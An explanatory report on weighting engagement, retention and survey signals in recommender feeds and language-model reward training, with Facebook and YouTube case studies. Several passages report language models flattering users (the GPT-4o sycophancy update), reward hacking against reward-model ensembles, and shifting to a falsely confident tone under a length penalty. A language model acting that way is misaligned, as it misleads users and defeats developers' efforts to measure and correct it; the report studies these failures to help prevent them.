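# Combining engagement, retention and survey signals in recommender systems and language model training

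## What the signals measure, and when adding them cancels their errors

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. The companies that build them want to give people something of value, but they cannot observe value. They can record behavior and answers, such as a click, a thumbs-up, a visit the next day or a reply to a questionnaire. Each record is a signal, or evidence of how good an item or a response was. A company that optimizes its system for a signal uses it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the company actually wants.

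Proxies have side effects, which are behaviors a system learns because the proxy rewards them, although users do not benefit. An example is headlines that promise more than the article delivers. The common remedy is to combine several signals in the hope that their errors cancel. Sometimes they do, but errors can also add up, as in the April 2025 update that made the GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) linked that behavior in part to an added thumbs-up signal. We can work out which will happen with simple arithmetic if we know how each kind of system uses its signals.

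### How a recommender ranks

The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its main feed describes a typical way to rank posts. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and other posts from the rest of the platform, then drops duplicates and posts by blocked authors. For each remaining post, it predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, which is negative for blocking, muting and reporting, and adds the products to get the post's score. After some adjustments, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed, it sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

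The value model is the formula that combines predicted behaviors into one score. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes leaked documents in which TikTok's value model was a weighted sum of four predictions: the chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of reporting it. For post B the chances are 5%, 3% and 0.2%. With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.25, so B comes first. If the weight on replies drops to 2, A scores 0.07 and B scores 0.01, so A comes first. Staff usually choose these weights by hand, as Milli, Pierson and Garg note. These staff draw on user surveys, their own judgment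 and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare the outcomes.

### How a language model learns from rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers update the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

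That last step can use more than one score. OpenAI describes rating each response on a weighted set of reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. It says "each one has its quirks". When a program can check the result, as it can for much mathematics and code, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of training. Signals from users matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, advice and ordinary conversation.

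So both kinds of system end up with a weighted sum of imperfect signals.

### Engagement, retention and surveys

Engagement is short-term activity on an item or a response, such as clicks, watch time, reactions and replies. It is plentiful and arrives within seconds, but optimizing for it often promotes clickbait. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) attributes this to engagement capturing a user's immediate reaction, so that it works well for jokes and pictures, which users can judge at once, and badly for factual claims, which take longer to judge. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is a thumbs-up, which a user can give before finding out whether the advice was good.

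Retention is whether a user is still active, or returns, after a set number of days. Cunningham argues that platforms care about engagement mainly as a means to retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase retention. Some clickbait lowers retention, because disappointed users drift away. But platforms that demoted abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics often saw retention fall too, which suggests that such material helps to bring people back. Retention is also measured per user rather than per item, so a company can only infer from experiments which items caused a user to return.

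Engagement and retention signals are largely implicit feedback, which companies infer from how people ordinarily use the product. A survey signal is a user's answer to a question about an item ("was this worth your time?"), or a model's prediction of that answer. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, so the heaviest users don't dominate the answers as they dominate the clicks, but the resulting data is sparse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Surveys also have side effects. For example, Cunningham reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative".

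The signals can still be useful. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says engagement signals are chosen because they indicate value, though they never align with it fully. A company that adds signals together needs to know how doing so affects this misalignment.

### Two signals and one side effect

Let V be the value of a response to the user and F the amount of some side effect in it, say flattery. Suppose that every signal has the form

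signal i = V + b_i F + noise

where b_i is the signal's bias toward flattery, and the noise is random, independent between signals and of variance 1. This is an illustration, and the numbers below describe no real product. The form is close to one in the research literature, though. Milli, Pierson and Garg write each predicted behavior as value plus a bias specific to that behavior, plus noise, plus a term for the producer's efforts to manipulate it.

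Suppose thumbs-up ratings have a bias of 2 and return visits a bias of 1, since flattery pleases people at once and also brings some of them back. The weights sum to 1, so the combined score still rises one for one with V. The score's bias is the weighted sum of the signals' biases, and its noise variance is the sum of the squared weights.

| Signals (bias) | Weights | Bias left | Noise variance |
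|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up (2), return visits (1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up (2), return visits (1) | −1 and 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Thumbs-up (2), survey (−1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up (2), survey (−1) | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0 | 0.56 |

Weighting thumbs-up and return visits equally halves the noise variance of a single signal, to 0.5, but leaves a flattery bias of 1.5, compared with 1 for return visits alone. Weights of −1 on thumbs-up and 2 on return visits remove the bias, since −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0, but raise the noise variance tenfold, to 5.

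A survey with a bias of −1 could replace return visits. It might ask people a week later whether the advice turned out well, so that those who acted on flattery rate it lower. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 then cancel the effect of flattery, with a noise variance of about 0.56, only slightly above the minimum for two signals.

Cancelling flattery leaves a lot of noise when the signals have similar biases. For two signals with biases b₁ and b₂, the combination that cancels flattery has noise variance (b₁² + b₂²)/(b₁ − b₂)², which is 25 for biases of 2 and 1.5. If the biases are equal, no weights can cancel the flattery without also cancelling the value, because both signals then contain value and flattery in the same proportion.

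If thumbs-up has a weight of −1, then of two responses that bring users back equally often, the one they liked more gets the lower score. This makes sense within the model, because a thumbs-up without a matching return visit suggests flattery. Cunningham derives a formula for predicting retention from engagement and quality that can also produce a negative weight. If engagement correlates at 0.3 with retention, quality at 0.6 with retention, and engagement at 0.7 with quality, the formula gives engagement a weight of about −0.24, even though engagement alone predicts higher retention. A product team may still be reluctant to penalize approval. Milli, Pierson and Garg restrict their weights to zero or more, and X describes negative weights only for actions such as blocks, mutes and reports.

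Large weights of opposite sign also magnify errors in the estimated biases. If the true bias of return visits is 1.2 instead of the assumed 1, weights of −1 and 2 leave a bias of 0.4. An error of the same size in the survey's bias, −0.8 instead of −1, leaves a bias of 0.13 when the survey is used instead of return visits.

Full cancellation is not always the best choice, either. Suppose the average of F² across responses is 1, equal to each signal's noise variance. The score's expected squared error as a measure of V is then the squared leftover bias plus the variance of the score's noise. For thumbs-up and return visits, this error is 2.75 with equal weights and 5 with full cancellation. The minimum is 2, reached by ignoring thumbs-up and using only return visits. If the average of F² rises to 4, the best weights become −0.5 for thumbs-up and 1.5 for return visits. Cancellation helps more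 when responses contain more flattery, and training on a flawed score tends to increase flattery.

Milli, Pierson and Garg prove a related trade-off for recommenders. Leaving manipulation aside, the best weight on a behavior is proportional to its faithfulness (how much more likely users are to do it on the better of two items) divided by the variance of its prediction. If a behavior is twice as faithful as another but its prediction has four times the variance, it gets half the weight.

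### Independent noise and shared bias

Averaging N signals of the same kind divides their noise variance by N if their noise is independent, but leaves any bias they share unchanged. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) works this out for repeated numerical estimates by a language model, and shows that if the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average never falls below ρ times that of a single estimate. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.95 in its experiments, so by this formula averaging any number of estimates would remove at most 30% of the variance.

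The same distinction applies when the average is used as a training reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers many reward models drawn independently from the same source. If their errors average out to zero, a language model trained ideally on their mean approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. If the reward models share a bias, meaning an error in the same direction, training on their mean converges just as reliably, but to a model fitted to that bias.

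Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against groups of reward models. Groups did better than single reward models, and groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in the last stage of tuning. With both kinds of group, language models still engaged in reward hacking, which means raising their reward by exploiting flaws in the reward models instead of doing the task better. This happened because all the members of a group made similar errors.

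Signals can agree and still be wrong, because they may share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows this by splitting the errors of a panel of judges into a part they have in common, which moves the average, and a part in which they differ. Disagreement reveals only the second part. In the example above, thumbs-up and return visits have biases of 2 and 1, which amount to a common error of 1.5 with a difference of 0.5 either way. Both signals would be too high for a flattering response, so their agreement would be weak evidence of its quality. Thumbs-up and the survey have biases of 2 and −1, which amount to a common error of only 0.5 with a difference of 1.5 either way. These two signals would differ widely on the same response, but their average would be much less biased.

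### How many side effects a set of signals can cancel

Real signals have more than one flaw. Suppose both signals also favor responses that sound confident, regardless of accuracy, with a bias of 1 in thumbs-up and 2 in the survey. The weights of 1/3 and 2/3 that remove the flattery bias leave a bias of about 1.67 toward confident tone, and any other split of the weights would bring back some flattery bias.

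Adding a third signal restores that freedom. If expert fact-checks have no bias toward flattery and a bias of −1 toward confident tone, then weights of 1/8 on thumbs-up, 1/4 on the survey and 5/8 on the fact-checks cancel both biases, with a noise variance of 0.47.

In general, k signals can cancel at most k − 1 distinct side effects, because cancelling each one imposes an equation on the weights and keeping V in the score imposes another. Two side effects that always occur in the same proportion across the signals count as one. If every signal is equally prone to a side effect, no number of signals can cancel it. A company that adds a fourth engagement measure to three similar ones therefore gains less than it would if the measures differed more.

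### Where knowledge of the biases comes from

The examples so far took the biases as given, but they cannot be determined from the signals alone. Thumbs-up was V + 2F and return visits were V + F. If we define value as V + F instead of V, return visits measure it perfectly and thumbs-up has a bias of only 1. Both descriptions fit every recorded thumbs-up and return visit equally well. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves a similar result for the people who compare responses to produce training data. A model can absorb their shared bias as if it were part of the reward, but it cannot absorb individual deviations from that bias in the same way.

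Something outside the signals has to determine what counts as value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) do this explicitly. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable behind the clicks, likes and replies on Twitter, and choose one behavior as an anchor whose relation to value they assume in advance. They assume that a user who presses the anchor, the "See less often" button, almost certainly did not value the tweet. With that assumption and some others about how the behaviors depend on one another, they can estimate the probability that a user valued a tweet from everything the user did. Retweets came out as stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies as stronger evidence than clicks.

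The paper acknowledges a weakness in one step of the method, which compares tweets shown at random with tweets picked by the ranking algorithm and attributes the difference in behavior to a difference in value. If the algorithm has long optimized for clicks, people may click more on its picks for reasons other than value. The anchor also rests on judgment, and a wrong assumption about the button would introduce errors into every weight that depends on it.

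### What optimization does to the leftover error

A small bias in a score is often tolerable in measurement but less so in training. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a language model from its starting point by subtracting a divergence penalty of strength λ from the reward. In the ideal solution, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it, the trained model's probability of giving a response is the original probability times e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

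The equal-weight mix leaves a bias of 1.5. If two responses have equal value but one has a unit more flattery, training at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the flattering response over the plain one by 4.5. The factor rises to 20 at λ = 0.5 and about 400 at λ = 0.25, even though the error in the score stays the same.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned school mathematics from the verdicts of several evaluating models instead of correct answers. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the combined reward kept rising. Training with a single evaluator led to the same late collapse.

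Optimization can also change which biases matter. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length, a standard correction because many reward models favor long answers. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers' explanation is that, with length penalized, training raised the reward through a correlated flaw instead, a confident tone.

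A result by Lamparth and colleagues undercuts the approach of measuring the biases once and solving for the weights. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true value of every response in the set. The trained model writes different responses, and the relation between reward and flaw may differ among them. Developers have to examine what the model produces after training, and check for more flaws than the one they set out to fix. None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

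### Choosing items and writing text

A recommender chooses among existing items. If its score favors flattery or outrage, the most damage it can do on a given day is to show the most flattering or outrageous items available. A language model writes its own output, so training can shift the whole range of that output toward whatever the score favors.

As a rough illustration, suppose flattery among a model's original responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to value. A system that picks the most flattering of 10,000 responses gets one that is, on average, about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Ideal training with a leftover bias of 1.5 moves the average response up by 1.5/λ, which is 3 standard deviations at λ = 0.5 and 6 at λ = 0.25, a level that only about one original response in a billion reaches.

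In practice, training achieves less reward than the theoretical maximum for a given amount of drift from the original model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three common training methods with best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. At the same drift, best-of-N achieved more reward than any of the three and came close to the maximum. But at the largest drift it needed nearly 10,000 responses per request, which is too expensive for a product. A trained model needs only one response per request.

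The two fields differ less over months than over a day, because people adapt what they write to the recommender. In the model of Milli, Pierson and Garg, producers put effort into provoking each behavior in proportion to its weight, and less when the behavior is harder to provoke. The weights therefore change the signals they combine. This doesn't harm users in the model, because two equally capable producers exert the same effort and the ranking stays the same. Actual producers differ in skill and in their willingness to manipulate, and the ranking shifts in favor of those who manipulate more. But they need time to learn what the ranking rewards, whereas a language model learns what its training rewards before the first user sees the result.

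## Facebook's news feed: how weights on reactions and comments were set and revised

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed, the ranked list of posts users see when they open the site, to maximize a weighted sum of reactions, comments and shares. The company called this sum "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The documents cover about three years in which staff set the weights, discovered side effects and argued over corrections.

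### How staff chose the points

Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company feared users would eventually leave. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly gave a different reason, citing research that interacting with friends was better for people's well-being than passively watching videos.

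According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to pick the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some people's posts a few more likes and others' a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

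| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. It then multiplied the points by a factor based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different scale, with 30 points for some replies to invitations.

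A significant comment was worth as much as 30 likes, whether it was friendly or angry. In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying". The post drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them were long enough to count as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes from the same people.

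*Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli and colleagues, quotes a leaked note saying that staff derived the base weights from experiments that measured an interaction's value to the post's author. But the feed used the weights to choose posts for readers. A comment may well please the author and encourage another post, but readers may get nothing from a post that provokes many comments. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the company's research seemed limited, since the document mentioned no survey about the content of posts or comments.

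### More interaction, lower-quality feeds

The change soon had different effects on engagement, retention and survey results. It slowed the fall in comments and, in tests from August 2018, mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Accounts conflict on whether time spent rose or fell. Hagey and Horwitz say it fell, as Facebook had predicted, while an internal note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose.

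The gain in retention was uneven too. By April 2018 staff had found that the new ranking reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they were adding more video to the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions, Facebook's count of visits.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the formula. An internal memo from November 2018 reported that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and across 13 other publishers and domains. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

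These witnesses had interests of their own. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively may prefer to blame an algorithm. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own data. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the formula weighted heavily.

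The company replied that it was not the main cause of political division. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from 2021, argued that polarization in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people used it. Experiments during the 2020 US election, reported by Fortune (2023), give this some support. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no measurable effect on users' polarization, though switching off reshares reduced the news they saw from untrustworthy sources. But the staff's main complaint was that the formula had changed what people wrote. The experiments could not measure this because they changed only selected users' feeds, while publishers and parties went on writing for everyone else's.

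One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing its influence on posts about health and civic matters, such as politics, cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension if it had a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". According to an undated Facebook planning document, one practical reason for the extension was that the software that identified civic posts missed a lot of them in many at-risk countries.

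Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The ranking predictions listed by Meta, Facebook's parent company, still include the number of further comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it.

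### The angry reaction goes from five points to zero

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Before the 2018 change, an employee asked whether giving them five times the weight of a like would favor controversial posts over agreeable ones. Colleagues replied that it could, and that the company was working to avoid promoting posts that bait people into reacting, according to a Canal Meio news report.

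The table shows how the weights changed. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical post with 20 likes and 20 angry reactions. A competing post with 100 likes always scores 100.

| Period | Angry | Other reactions | Points for the angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 120 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50 |
| From about October 2020 | 0 | Love and care 2; haha, wow and sad 1 | 20 |

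Evidence against equal weights accumulated during 2019. In April an employee was collecting examples of political figures exploiting anger. By November, researchers had found that angry, haha and wow reactions were more common on low-quality civic news, civic misinformation and anti-vaccine posts than on other civic and health posts. In December a researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had once suggested the angry face to a user who wanted a "dislike" button. Using it that way would have caused the formula to show the user more of the posts they disliked.

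Managers still hesitated to treat the reactions differently. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* describes a 2019 proposal to reduce the reactions' value, which the company dropped at the last moment. Facebook then cut all the weights equally in early 2020. A researcher attributed the caution to concern about "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". But weighting the reactions equally was also a judgment, since it treated an angry reaction as being as good a sign of value as a love reaction.

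A July 2020 report also found that the more haha reactions a civic post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Haha was still the most common reaction to civic posts. On a joke, the same reaction probably means that the viewer found it funny, so a single weight for all posts will be wrong for some of them. The final scale gave haha one point on every type of post.

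Staff narrowed the weight for the angry reaction to 0 or 0.5. They asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public and settled on 0, Metz reports. Facebook's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of the Washington Post's reporting. The angry reaction's new weight may not explain the whole reduction, because the same overhaul changed the other weights and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments.

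According to a Cato Institute commentary, critics made too much of the angry reaction. All the emoji reactions had the same weight, and people used love 25 to 30 times as often as angry, so love had far more influence on the feed as a whole. That is a fair point about totals, but the two reactions tend to go to different posts, and a large boost for wedding photos does not offset a smaller one for false news. People's infrequent use of the angry reaction may also explain why activity fell so little when Facebook removed its weight.

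### Demoting posts that users call "bad for the world"

Besides changing weights, Facebook could demote a post by lowering its score if a model predicted that the post was harmful. This did not always work. Nieman Lab reports that some posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving the score still left them at the top of the feed.

In November 2020 Facebook shared the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" with its staff. The experiments reduced the reach of posts with a high predicted probability (the "P") that users would call them bad for the world. An internal memo quoted by SFist (2020) called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". According to Gizmodo, the stricter version reduced the number of visits and the time people spent on the site. Facebook rolled out a milder version that had less effect on either. Gizmodo gives no figures, so it is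 unclear how much of the reduction in harmful posts the milder version kept.

Here, a prediction of users' own judgments conflicted with a retention signal, and staff weakened the demotion until it no longer reduced visits much. Zuckerberg's condition for the downstream MSI change was similar. In both decisions, the weight of the new signal depended on how much loss the company would accept in an existing metric, which is a separate question from how well the signal identified harmful posts. The fall in visits may mean that harmful posts bring people back, or that the model demoted many posts people had good reason to enjoy.

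### A theory of how to choose weights

Milli and colleagues approach the choice mathematically, describing each behavior by three properties. The first two, which appeared in the previous section, are value-faithfulness, or how much more likely users are to do it on the better of two items, and noisiness, the variance of its prediction. Noisiness tends to be larger for rare behaviors because there is less data to learn from. The third, strategy-robustness, is how hard it is for a producer to provoke the behavior without making the item better.

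The model has one user and two producers, each with one item. On reflection, the user would value one item more than the other. The system ranks the two items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviors. The user's benefit is the probability that the better item ranks first. A producer's benefit is the probability that its own item ranks first, minus A·e²/2 for each behavior it manipulates, where e is the effort it spends on that behavior and A is the behavior's strategy-robustness.

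Suppose first that nobody manipulates. If behavior j has weight w_j, value-faithfulness VF_j and prediction variance σ_j², then

probability that the better item comes first = Φ( Σ w_j VF_j / √(2 Σ w_j² σ_j²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The numerator is the expected gap between the two scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the noise in that gap. The probability is highest when each weight is proportional to VF_j/σ_j², the rule from the previous section.

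Ignoring noise when setting weights makes a ranking less accurate. Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, and comments have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4. With the best weights, 2/3 on clicks and 1/3 on comments, the better item ranks first 84% of the time. Weighting by value-faithfulness alone puts 1/3 on clicks and 2/3 on comments, and the better item ranks first 80% of the time.

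When both producers can manipulate the behaviors, each puts effort f·w_j/A_j into behavior j in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its effort. Here f measures how likely a slightly higher score is to change the order. As the previous section noted, these equal efforts leave the ranking unchanged, so the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy the behaviors are to manipulate.

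Producers are worse off because their effort gains them nothing. Their average benefit is 1/2 minus the disutility of that effort. The weights that serve them best therefore favor behaviors that are hard to manipulate. Higher value-faithfulness also helps them, because it widens the gap between the two scores and makes overtaking harder.

More noise always harms the user, but its effect on producers depends on how much noise there already is. In the following example, the expected gap between the scores is 1, and the single behavior has a weight of 1 and a strategy-robustness of 4.

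| Standard deviation of noise in the gap | Better item comes first | Effort by each producer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.060 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.024 |

Producers put in the most effort when the noise in the ranking is about as large as the gap between them. If there is much less noise, a bit of extra effort won't change the order because it is nearly certain. Effort is also largely wasted when there is so much noise that the order is mostly luck. Better predictions may therefore intensify competition among producers, even as they make the ranking more accurate for users.

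Precise, low-noise predictions discourage manipulation only if the effort of overtaking a competitor outweighs the value of first place, a condition the paper's proof omits. The proof checks only whether a producer would gain from a small change in effort. If strategy-robustness is 1 instead of 4, the worse producer can close the whole gap of 1 with effort that lowers its utility by about 0.5, while first place is worth 1. With very little noise, the producer gains from making that large change, so two producers making almost no effort are not in equilibrium.

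Facebook's experience suggests a further limit of the model, which treats each item's value as fixed, so the only harm a user can suffer is seeing two items in the wrong order. When the Polish party moved to 80% negative posts, the posts themselves changed. If its rivals did the same, the order of the parties in the feed could stay the same while every reader got a nastier debate. The theorem that users can ignore strategy-robustness does not cover that case. Milli and colleagues note that it would also fail if producers' effort improved their items.

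### The test on 70 million links

Milli and colleagues tested their rule on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The dataset includes the number of views and of each type of reaction for every link, broken down by users' age, gender and political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and the researchers corrected for it when estimating how likely people were to react to a link.

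The researchers had no direct measure of value, so they assumed that a love reaction signals one unit of it. They defined the value-faithfulness of every other reaction as its correlation with love across the dataset. To calculate a link's total value, they multiplied the count of each reaction by its correlation with love and summed the results. This resembles the anchor method of Milli, Belli and Hardt, with love in place of the "See less often" button. To measure noisiness, they re-estimated the reaction probabilities on 100 random resamples of 1,000 links and recorded how much the estimates varied.

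They compared three sets of weights on data from 2017. The first followed their rule, the second used value-faithfulness alone, and the third was Facebook's scale of one point for a like and five for every other reaction. Each month they recalculated the first two sets and used them to rank the next month's links, including only links with at least 100,000 views.

The rule put the most weight on love and wow reactions, while value-faithfulness alone favored love and like. The rule's top links had the highest total value of the three, even though the value-faithfulness weights came directly from the definition of value. The rule's top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rate as more reliable.

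The fact-checks and website ratings are the stronger evidence, because neither depends on the assumption about love reactions. That assumption is questionable because popular links collect more reactions of every kind, so some of the correlation with love probably reflects popularity instead of value. The heavy weight on wow is also surprising, since Facebook's staff later found that wow reactions were more common on civic misinformation. A reaction can be predictable and correlate with love across all links but still be a bad sign on political ones.

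The test was also easier than real ranking because the estimated reaction probabilities came from the same month as the links they ranked, although the weights came from the previous month. It covered only the six reactions and left out comments and reshares, which could earn up to 30 points under MSI and which staff blamed for much of the damage.

The main limitation is that the researchers reordered old links only in their data and never changed anyone's feed. The reactions came from people whom Facebook's own ranking had already shown those links, and they might have reacted differently to another selection. The data also cannot show whether users would have visited more or less often, which was the deciding question for the strict "bad for the world" demotion. It cannot show how publishers would have responded to a large reward for wow reactions either. Milli and colleagues consider this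 kind of response the hardest of the three properties to measure, because producers take time to adapt and learn tactics from one another, and they suggest asking producers directly. Facebook had such testimony in Peretti's 2018 email.

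## Survey answers alongside watch time at YouTube and Facebook

Facebook staff used surveys mostly to learn how the weights had already changed the feed. YouTube went further and used viewers' answers in the ranking itself, after two measures of behavior had proved inadequate.

### From clicks to watch time to star ratings

In 2011 YouTube ranked videos to attract clicks and views. This rewarded clickbait, since a click counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* quotes a YouTube presenter, Alves, calling clicks and views "not that great of a metric". In 2012 the company added watch time, which increases little if viewers leave after noticing that a title is misleading.

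An hour that a viewer regrets adds as much watch time as an hour that the viewer values. YouTube therefore began to measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable, by asking viewers for a one-to-five-star rating of a video they had watched.

In 2019, separately from its survey work, YouTube cut its recommendations of borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. According to a YouTube handout, this reduced the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to by 70% that year. A satisfaction survey is a poor tool for this job if, as Cunningham reports, people often rate misinformation as informative.

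### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube chose the videos it suggested to someone already watching one. Several algorithms gathered a few hundred candidates, such as videos on the same topic or videos that people often watched with the current one. A neural network then predicted the viewer's engagement with each candidate (clicks and time spent watching) and satisfaction with it (likes, dismissals and ratings).

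Staff combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication" and tuned the weights by hand until both engagement and satisfaction did well. Zhao and colleagues give no formula, but the usual form is

score = (predicted watch time)^a × (predicted satisfaction)^b

Suppose video A has a predicted watch time of 10 minutes and a predicted satisfaction of 0.3, while video B has 5 minutes and 0.8. If a and b are both 1, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so B ranks first. If b drops to 0.5, A scores 5.5 and B scores 4.5, so A ranks first. With the product, unlike with Facebook's sum, a video with almost no predicted satisfaction scores close to zero however long people watch it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the earlier arithmetic about cancelling biases also applies to the logarithms of the signals.

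The harder problem was making one network predict such different things. In the standard design, all the predictions share the network's lower layers, which can hurt accuracy when the behaviors have little to do with one another. Zhao and colleagues added several small networks, called experts, and gave each prediction task a gate that decides how much to use each expert. For task k and input x, the blended output is

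f_k(x) = Σ g_k,i(x) f_i(x)

where f_i(x) is the output of expert i and the gate values g_k,i(x) sum to 1. In the trained model, the satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a small subset of the experts, while some engagement tasks shared several experts with one another.

The team compared the designs in live tests on YouTube. They measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos, and satisfaction from survey ratings.

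| Design | Multiplications in the model | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared layers | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

At either size, the experts' better predictions improved both engagement and satisfaction. But every version ranked videos using both engagement and satisfaction predictions, so the test didn't measure how much the satisfaction predictions added to a ranking by engagement alone.

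Zhao and colleagues also corrected a bias in the engagement data. People click on videos near the top of a list partly because of where the videos appear. A small side network learned the effect of position during training, and the system left position out when it ranked videos after training. This raised the engagement measure by 0.24%, whereas giving the main network position as an input lowered it by 0.07%.

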